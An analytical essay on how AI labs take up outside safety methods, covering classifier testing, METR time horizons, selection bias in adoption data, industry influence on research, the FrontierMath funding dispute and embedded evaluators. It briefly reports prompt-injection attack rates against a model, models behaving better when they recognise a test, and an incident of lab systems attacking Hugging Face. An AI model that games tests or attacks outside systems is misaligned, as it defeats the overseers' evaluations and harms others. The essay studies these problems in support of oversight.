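Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. Both institutes tested several versions of the constitutional classifiers before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could see the classifiers' scores directly, and at critical times the teams were in contact every day. Most findings led to specific repairs, but after one the company restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness. The restructuring may have been the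 move to exchange classifiers, since Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for testing versions of their system.

These collaborations had several conditions that earlier partnerships lacked. The engineers who received a report could change the product themselves. They already maintained the safeguards, so they handled each finding as part of their routine repairs, much as engineers at Facebook handled Infer's warnings during code review. By contrast, the American cities that ran joint trials of new letters often had nobody whose job was to keep sending them.

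But the testers only supplied findings, and lab engineers decided which safeguards to build in response. A lab's quick response to a serious security flaw is also weak evidence of how it would treat an outsider's proposal for a new training method, which would take longer and might never prove useful.

Everyone who has described these results took part in the work. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considers OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' accounts for details. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the testing with concrete security improvements and also refers readers to the companies for details. Neither company's account gives success rates for the same set of attacks before and after the repairs. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other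 tests on its biological safeguards, so its own staff or other testers might have found some of the same flaws.

A classifier for nuclear risks comes closer to co-design. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and has deployed it on Claude's traffic. This fits von Hippel's argument about sticky information. The NNSA presumably could not publish a full list of dangerous nuclear questions, and it had no access to Claude's users, so neither side could easily have built the classifier alone. Anthropic says early data suggest the classifier works well with real conversations. It planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build something similar with the NNSA. If they do, the method will have spread partly by push.

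### Inspect

Most methods that outsiders develop without a lab's help are measurements or tools. UK AISI released Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing models, in May 2024. Researchers can use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed records. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names some organisations that use Inspect. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then gave up its own software, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to it.

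UK AISI says that companies also use Inspect, but its examples are all evaluators and government institutions, not AI labs. Other organisations have clearly adopted Inspect, but the best-documented users do the same kind of work as its makers. As with responsible-AI toolkits, specialists were well placed to use a general tool. Inspect can still affect labs indirectly, because evaluators such as Apollo test labs' models before release.

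### Time horizons and other outside measures

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

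One way to write such a curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h divided by 4^(1/b). If h is four hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If the model then improves only on long tasks, the new curve might have an h of five hours and a b of 0.8. The 80% horizon would fall to about 53 minutes, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

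METR (2026) gives this as a limitation of its method, because a curve with only two parameters cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR also explains why a time horizon does not translate directly into how much AI speeds up research. Estimating that speedup would require data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the results, from sources such as software logs or screen recordings. A lab can collect such data on its own staff far more easily than an outsider can. Anyone can calculate a time horizon for a public model, but they may need a lab's help to work out what it means for that lab.

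Labs have given METR a good deal of access to their models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. Its *Progress Report* (2026) adds a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study also used information from the companies about how they use AI agents. This access does not show that labs use time horizons in their own decisions.

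According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. METR had estimated the model's time horizon, but that may not have measured what Anthropic wanted to know, which was whether the model could do jobs at Anthropic. Still, a survey of 16 employees is a weak basis for a judgment about risk, and the respondents worked for the company whose model was under review.

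Google offers a better example of a lab using an outside measure. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the model's abilities with thresholds above which the company would require stronger safeguards. Google tested the model's AI research ability with tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that METR published in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models but stayed well below the level that would have triggered an alert. Google also used a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as one source of evidence on biological risk. These measures helped Google decide whether it could release the model without further protections, which is instrumental use.

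Other labs have taken up outside tests. A 2025 system card from Anthropic includes a data-processing task from METR in its autonomy evaluations. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, to see whether instructions hidden in documents or web pages could misdirect GPT-6 Astra. They used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests in the first half of 2026. An estimated 8.5% succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The results appeared in Astra's system card that September, only months after the contests.

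Labs rarely say why they pass over a method, but they sometimes explain why they stop using one. Google retired several cybersecurity tests because they added little to what its main benchmark showed. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for hidden instructions because recent models did too well on them. Measures built outside the labs also become too easy. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 leading models could do many of them, so METR had to build longer ones. A lab that declines to adopt a measure may therefore have judged correctly that it will soon be obsolete.

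### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in other ways besides whether a lab took part in the design.

| Method | Who set the question | Who needed access to models | What changed before or during use | Evidence of routine use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic, including live traffic | Most of the original architecture | Anthropic describes deployed versions | A year from first paper to redesign |
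| Anti-scheming training | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI to train, Apollo to test | Not public | OpenAI already used the basic technique | Not public |
| Government safeguard testing | Labs and governments | Testers, including unreleased versions | Specific repairs and one restructuring | Labs report repairs to products | One business day to several months |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Nobody, to build the tool | Users added features | Named users are evaluators and governments | Apollo switched after a three-month trial |
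| Time horizons | METR | METR, often through public models | Longer tasks as models improved | METR measures labs' models | About five months to a pre-release test of GPT-5 |
| RE-Bench | METR | Google, to run it on Gemini | Google set its own alert threshold | Google's risk report | About a year |

The methods that changed a model or its safeguards all needed a lab's participation. A lab has to run any new training itself, and it will not do so without some reason to expect a benefit. An outside researcher can try a training method on a model with public weights, but the lab must repeat the work at much greater cost to learn whether the method helps its own model without making it worse at other things.

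Measurements need much less involvement from the lab. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can often test it, and a lab can add a published set of tasks directly to its evaluation software. Adding a test doesn't require changing the product, and the lab can stop running the test if it proves uninformative. Testing a model before its release requires the lab's permission, but not its help with design. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4, with outside teams applying their own methods.

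A fairer test of partnership would compare measurements that labs helped design with measurements they did not, and do the same for training methods. Too few cases of either kind have been documented to do this now. Comparing joint training studies with outside measurements would be misleading, because if the outside measurements reached labs more often, the reason might just be that measurements are easier to adopt.

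Linear probes show that a lab can use a published idea even when the published method doesn't fit its needs. Academic researchers had described such probes by 2016, and McKenzie and others published a closely related version in 2025. Their probe classified a whole text at once, but Anthropic needed one that could classify a reply while Claude was writing it, because users see the words as they are written. Anthropic's training examples also had only one label per conversation, even though a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The team therefore averaged the probe's scores over several words, so that one odd word could not stop a reply, and trained it mainly on the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

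Anthropic's engineers do not seem to have needed a partnership with the earlier researchers. They could read the published work and had knowledge of their own system that the researchers lacked. A survey that looked for the original probe in Anthropic's product would miss this kind of transfer because the engineers had changed the probe so much.

### Why adoption rates can mislead

Suppose someone collected 100 safety methods of the same kind and found that labs adopted half of the co-designed ones but only a sixth of the others. This result could appear even if co-design had no effect, although it would look like strong evidence for co-design.

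Suppose labs already want 40 of the 100 methods because those methods address problems the labs are trying to solve. Labs adopt half of these 40, however researchers develop them, and only 5% of the other 60. Suppose also that 20 of the methods are co-designed, and that all 20 are among the 40 labs already want.

| Group | Methods | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-designed, already wanted | 20 | 10 | 50% |
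| Developed outside, already wanted | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Developed outside, not wanted | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| All developed outside | 80 | 13 | 16% |

Labs adopt 50% of the co-designed methods and 16% of the rest. But they adopt the methods they want at the same rate in both groups, so the whole difference comes from which methods they agreed to work on.

The numbers are invented, but the assumption behind them is realistic. Joint work takes engineers' time and often requires access to unreleased models, so a lab has good reason to reserve it for problems it already cares about. Anthropic was committed to preventing misuse before the government institutes tested its classifiers. OpenAI was using deliberative alignment before its study with Apollo appeared.

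Comparing only wanted methods would remove the bias in this example, but in practice nobody knows exactly which methods a lab wanted. If researchers judged this from public statements and were right about 80% of methods in each group, they would correctly label 16 of the 20 wanted outside methods, but they would also mislabel 12 of the 60 unwanted ones as wanted. Labs would adopt about 31% of those 28 methods, compared with 50% of the co-designed methods labeled as wanted. After this adjustment, co-design would still appear to raise adoption by 19 percentage points.

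Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If talking to a lab's engineers leads a researcher to drop a method the lab doesn't want and develop one it does, partnership has raised the chance of adoption in this example from 5% to 50%. An analyst who recorded what the lab wanted only after the conversation would treat the new method as wanted all along and wrongly conclude that partnership had no effect.

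### Data that would separate selection from effect

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to start a list of proposed methods before anyone chooses partners, and keep failed methods on it. Lab staff who will not work on a proposal would rate how much they want its problem solved. The list would also record each proposal's type (training method, measurement or tool), running cost and required access to models. Later, someone independent would check whether the lab had used the method in a product or a release decision.

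Random assignment would give the clearest answer, as in the imagined test with hospitals. If a lab had more acceptable proposals for joint work than it could support, it could choose among them at random, and the other researchers could work alone with the same funding. The random choice would have to come before the researchers fixed their questions, or the test would miss any benefit of choosing those questions with the lab.

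Such a trial would need more proposals than one lab could easily supply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 50% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 methods in each group. Several labs would probably have to pool their proposals and let someone outside the labs check what they did with each one.

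## What partnership costs in independence

A trial of co-designed methods would need someone outside the labs to check the results, because a lab has an interest in how its safety work looks. Any company that helps researchers study its own products has a similar interest, which can affect the findings even if nobody acts dishonestly.

### How a partner can shape findings

A company can influence what the public learns without changing any results, by supporting research on some questions and not others. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funds research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Such research may be sound, but it draws attention away from sugar. One could detect this kind of influence by comparing the topics of partnered and independent studies and, ideally, looking at the proposals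 the company turned down.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics of 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Such ties were more common in articles on how people share misinformation and less common in articles on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This could be because companies prefer research on their users to research on their products, or because they found it easier to work with people who already studied users, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

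A company that controls the data can also influence the findings, since researchers can analyse only what it hands over and usually have nothing to check it against. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for a dataset. They had already produced several papers from it when someone discovered that a large share of users was missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that this was deliberate. An auditor with access to the company's original records, or anyone with a second source of data, could catch such errors.

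Besides pressuring researchers, a company can shift the published record by funding only those whose methods tend to favour it, even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing funded and unfunded studies would reveal a gap. Comparing the same researchers' work before and after they received funding would help to show whether the money changed their conclusions or only went to people who already held them. Both comparisons depend on disclosure, which is poor in research on social media. Only 20% of the 295 articles mentioned a tie to industry. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

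A company may also ask to read a paper before publication. This can serve a good purpose, such as protecting users' privacy, but the company can also use it to delay or soften a result. Readers would need to see the drafts to know whether it did, because the contract only sets out what the company is allowed to do. Companies usually have more control over their own staff than over outside researchers, and staff often need approval before publishing. Four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some data. Meta says any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

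Fear of losing access is harder to document, because a researcher may drop a critical study before anyone objects to it. One could ask researchers about this in anonymous surveys, or check whether they become more critical once they no longer need the company. Some researchers have had reason to worry. X told certain researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month, and it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. These cases don't show how many researchers have changed their plans out of fear.

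Finally, people who work together for years may come to trust one another and see problems the same way. Records of joint papers, past jobs and peer review can show who is connected to whom. In the social media study, 34% of 80 academic editors had ties to the companies. About 11% of the papers these editors handled came from their own recent co-authors, and none of the editors without ties had handled a co-author's paper. To find out whether such ties change decisions, journals would have to send the same manuscripts to connected and unconnected reviewers.

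### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has the best measurements of industry influence, because companies pay for many trials of their own products and most trial reports declare who paid. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 earlier papers for Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Together, these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

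Lundh and colleagues report their results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
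| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from inadequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have found the same. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for this ratio and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

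Poor methods do not explain the gap. Reviewers usually judge a trial by whether it assigned patients at random, hid the assignments from the people enrolling patients, kept track of every patient and reported all its planned outcomes. Sponsored studies were no worse than others on these points, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment.

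These checks show whether a trial answers its question reliably, but not whether the question was fair. Suppose a company compares its new painkiller with half the usual dose of an older one. The trial could pass every check and still make the new drug look better than it is. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that Lundh and colleagues listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of its question, its design, conduct and analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, was concerned that no standard tool for assessing bias took sponsorship into account.

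Trials are expensive, so companies may test mainly the products they expect to work. That could explain the gap in favourable results without bias in any trial, but it cannot easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues think there is an industry bias that the usual checks miss. They are probably right, given the mismatch between conclusions and results, although only six papers measured it.

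Trial results also favour a company more often when it is more closely involved. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded entirely and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figure was 91% for trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% for those without one. It was 93% when only company staff analysed the data and 87% for other trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

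Readers often cannot tell how closely a sponsor was involved in a study. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials of cholesterol-lowering statins and found that only 20 of the 95 that declared industry funding described the sponsor's role.

AI safety has no set of similar trials with declared funding, so nobody can calculate such ratios for AI labs. Their bias could be larger or smaller than drug companies' bias. But the medical evidence suggests that readers cannot rule out bias by checking that a study followed good methods.

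### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now part of Meta, began an unusually careful partnership with outside academics to study how its platforms affected the US presidential election. Joshua Tucker, who teaches politics at New York University, and Talia Stroud, a communication researcher in Austin, Texas, led the academics and chose 15 others to join them. In three experiments, the partners changed what consenting users saw for three months. One removed reshared posts, another showed less from like-minded sources, and the third showed the newest posts first instead of a feed chosen by Facebook's algorithm. UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) reports that these changes greatly affected what people saw but had no significant effect on political polarisation.

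The partners had tried to block most of the ways Meta could influence the research. Meta covered the cost of the research, but the academics took no pay from the company. UT Austin says the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject them only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academic authors had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not censor findings. The partners also pre-registered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that others could check for unexplained changes. Meta invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly (Facebook, 2020).

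Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for later projects, because the academics had only "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes him saying more bluntly that this "is not independent at all".

He gave his reasons in an interview for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). The academics could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary employees of Meta, as some researchers do, but they refused in order to avoid financial ties. Instead, they checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Refusing employment therefore left them more dependent on Meta for data.

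They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used another kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding.

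Meta also influenced the questions. It let the academics vary existing features but not invent and test new ones. When the partners discussed which papers to finish first, Meta's researchers recommended the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. There were ordinary reasons to put experiments first, since they are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. The next paper, in 2024, also gives some reassurance. According to *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024), it tested what happened when people left Facebook and Instagram before the election and found an effect on polarisation that was close to zero. But most of the 16 planned papers were slow to appear, and Tech Policy Press's list had six when it was updated in May 2025.

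The safeguards did not cover what Meta would say about the results. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's president for global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation, and stressed that Meta had no power to restrict the findings. Wagner thought some of these claims went beyond the papers, and *Science* also objected. Few critics had said that Facebook alone causes polarisation, and a three-month experiment cannot show the effects of years of use. Stroud and Tucker did persuade Meta not to release the statement before the papers came out.

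### The dispute over the algorithm

In one of the experiments, Andy Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the algorithmic one and reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit unreliable news around the election. The comparison group therefore did not have Facebook's usual feed for part of the study, and Guess and colleagues' paper did not report this. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

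The two figures use different definitions of untrustworthy content, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy items, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If that 59 reflected a 24% cut from the emergency changes throughout the experiment, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown about 78. It would then have filtered out only about half as much untrustworthy content as the paper reported. The correction should be smaller than this, because the experiment began about six weeks before the election. However, Bagchi and colleagues think a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop.

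*Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports that Meta told *Science* it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time and stood by Clegg's statements. The original authors replied that their conclusions still held. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using during the study, and that their paper had warned that another algorithm might give different results. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

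These accounts may all be true. Meta may have announced the changes without explaining what they meant for the experiment, and the academics could have asked. Pre-registration committed the researchers to a plan but didn't require Meta to keep its product unchanged. Meta had good reason to act against election misinformation, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could also alter its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it.

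Two of the project's academics continued the argument about control in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), rejecting a claim that such research had let companies control how variables were coded. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that findings are hard to replicate if academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories. In the feed experiment, for example, Guess and colleagues identified content as untrustworthy if the user who posted it had two or more reports, which an outsider would need Facebook's records to check. Bagchi and colleagues instead used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets.

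### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. According to Fortune (2025), the public learned only after that that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

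Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

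Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the complaint public. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply and said the contract had limited what Epoch AI could say. Epoch AI later acknowledged in a statement that it could have told contributors the sponsor was an AI company, and promised to disclose future arrangements of this kind from the outset.

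Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems and had supported the decision to keep some solutions secret. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. No evidence contradicts this. But a reader in December 2024 could not have known that the company reporting the score also owned the test and had most of the answers. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the secret set.

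Even that test could detect only a large boost from access to the solutions. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 250 problems with shared solutions and the 50 without. By chance alone, its scores on the two sets could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points, so Epoch AI would probably have missed a boost smaller than that. OpenAI also had the text of the 50 problems whose solutions were withheld, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

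### Publication at OpenAI

The other dispute involved OpenAI's own staff. Gizmodo, drawing on a report in *WIRED*, says the company became more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings from its economic research team, such as estimates of how many jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025 and now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one colleague also left.

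Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns in an internal message, arguing that the company should help solve the problems AI causes as well as draw attention to them. OpenAI had already reassigned its economic researchers in 2024, when it disbanded the AGI Readiness team that had included them, according to Fortune (2024).

These reports rely on unnamed sources and a departing employee's message. Nobody has published drafts that would show what OpenAI held back, and a company can have ordinary reasons to reject a paper, such as weak evidence. Employees also accept limits on publishing that an academic partner could refuse. If the reports are right, though, the economic findings OpenAI publishes are a selection of what its researchers found.

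### What outsiders get wrong

Researchers who keep their distance from a company avoid many of these pressures, but they risk studying the wrong system. Platforms often require academics who collect posts to delete any that the platform later removes. Their data will then contain too few of the worst posts, so they will underestimate how much harmful content users saw. Outsiders can also seldom examine a platform's algorithm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues strongly criticize industry influence but do not want to end collaboration, which they acknowledge can provide data that academics could not otherwise get and helps turn research into products and policies. Wagner thinks the academics who worked on Meta's election experiments could not have run them without the company.

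Similarly, outsiders who test AI models can usually examine only publicly available models, and the lab may have replaced a model by the time their paper appears. They might report a flaw that the lab has already fixed, or reassure readers about an old model when the company is using a more capable one internally. Public data can also mislead them, as with the two Anthropic classifiers that looked equally strict on public conversations but not on real traffic. There is little systematic evidence on how often these gaps lead outsiders to the wrong conclusion.

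Researchers can sometimes get platform data without a partnership. Bagchi and colleagues got their data from Meta under a sharing agreement, but the company had no part in their study and did not review it. They still depended on Meta, which had not updated the dataset since 2022. Some researchers have run experiments without a platform's help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a commentary by Tucker and a colleague on one such experiment, in which changing the rank of posts that expressed partisan animosity did alter polarisation. The Meta studies changed feeds in other ways, so this result does not contradict them, but it shows that outsiders can sometimes test a question that a company has not chosen to study.

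### Building a method and judging one

How much independence researchers need depends on whether they are helping to build something or deciding whether it is safe. Researchers who develop a monitoring method with a lab's engineers want it to work, and the lab usually does too. The engineers make the project more useful if they steer it towards a method that is cheap enough to run. Other people can test the method and find out if it is poor.

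An evaluator produces a verdict, and a lab that wants to release a model benefits from a favourable one whether or not it is correct. Most readers cannot repeat the evaluation. The lab's influence over the research question can therefore help a builder but mislead an evaluator. Dropping a problem that the lab does not care about may save a builder a year of wasted work, but it may lead an evaluator to leave out the test that the model would have failed.

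Control over publication has a similar effect. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and that an evaluation wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If a lab commissions one evaluation and must publish it, a model that passes has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If the lab instead commissions three evaluations, whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable one, a model with a favourable report has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, even though every evaluator did honest work. A team can legitimately try three designs for a safeguard and keep the best one. The problem arises only if the team quotes the winning design's test score without mentioning the other two, because it is then judging its own method.

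Many projects involve both kinds of work. In the anti-scheming study, OpenAI and Apollo measured the effect of their own training. OpenAI also cited British testers' favourable view of safeguards the testers had helped repair. FrontierMath could have been an ordinary purchase if OpenAI had used it only to guide its own research. The dispute arose because the same problems were also used to produce a public score.

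People who help build a safeguard know it well and have good reason to test it, but they should not be the only ones to judge it, because they would be assessing their own work as well as their partner's. Independent assessment matters more for some AI safety methods than it did for Infer, whose users could see whether a reported bug was real. If a training method has taught a model to behave well only when tested, both the lab and its partners could honestly believe they had succeeded.

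## Outside evaluators working inside AI labs

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab to judge its models or safety practices, not to help build them. Several labs promised to admit such evaluators in 2026, and the first agreements differ in what the evaluators can see and what they can publish.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A lab's staff use a model long before the public does, so a misaligned model could do harm before anyone outside has tested it. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers cannot check those procedures with access to the model alone. Finally, a model may recognise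 a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo points to an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that the problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it stood to gain from this conclusion, but its point about testing procedures is hard to dispute.

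### The September pledges

In September 2026, leaders of several labs called for slower frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies promised outsiders "employee-like access" to how they train, test and deploy models. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI.

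OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter. The promise followed the alarm over the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the two companies also pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a lab could arguably keep it by sending a finished model to an outside team.

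Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay protects the public when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use, but it also gives a lab some control over when bad news appears. Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if labs gave their findings little weight in decisions.

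### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter lists five conditions that labs should accept if they want the public to believe the evaluators' results.

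Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Labs should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Each lab should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should be free to describe their methods, access and terms, to speak directly to the lab's board, and to publish their evidence as well as their findings. They also need funding that will continue after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data, and be able to talk privately with staff.

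The signatories accept that labs need a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from a report before publication. They would limit its duration and allow it only to protect privacy, security, public safety, customers' information and critical intellectual property. But much of a lab's value lies in knowing how to train models, so a lab could remove a great deal and still claim to be protecting critical intellectual property.

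Some signatories worked for evaluators that labs later let in. They included the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and a member of METR's policy staff. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers would benefit from wide access. Within two months, Transluce had agreed to much narrower access than the letter calls for.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

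Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received equipment and workspace at the company and could use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides what information belongs in those categories. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

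The company defends this approach by arguing that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can examine that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. This should work well if the public trusts the evaluators and can see enough to judge their reasoning.

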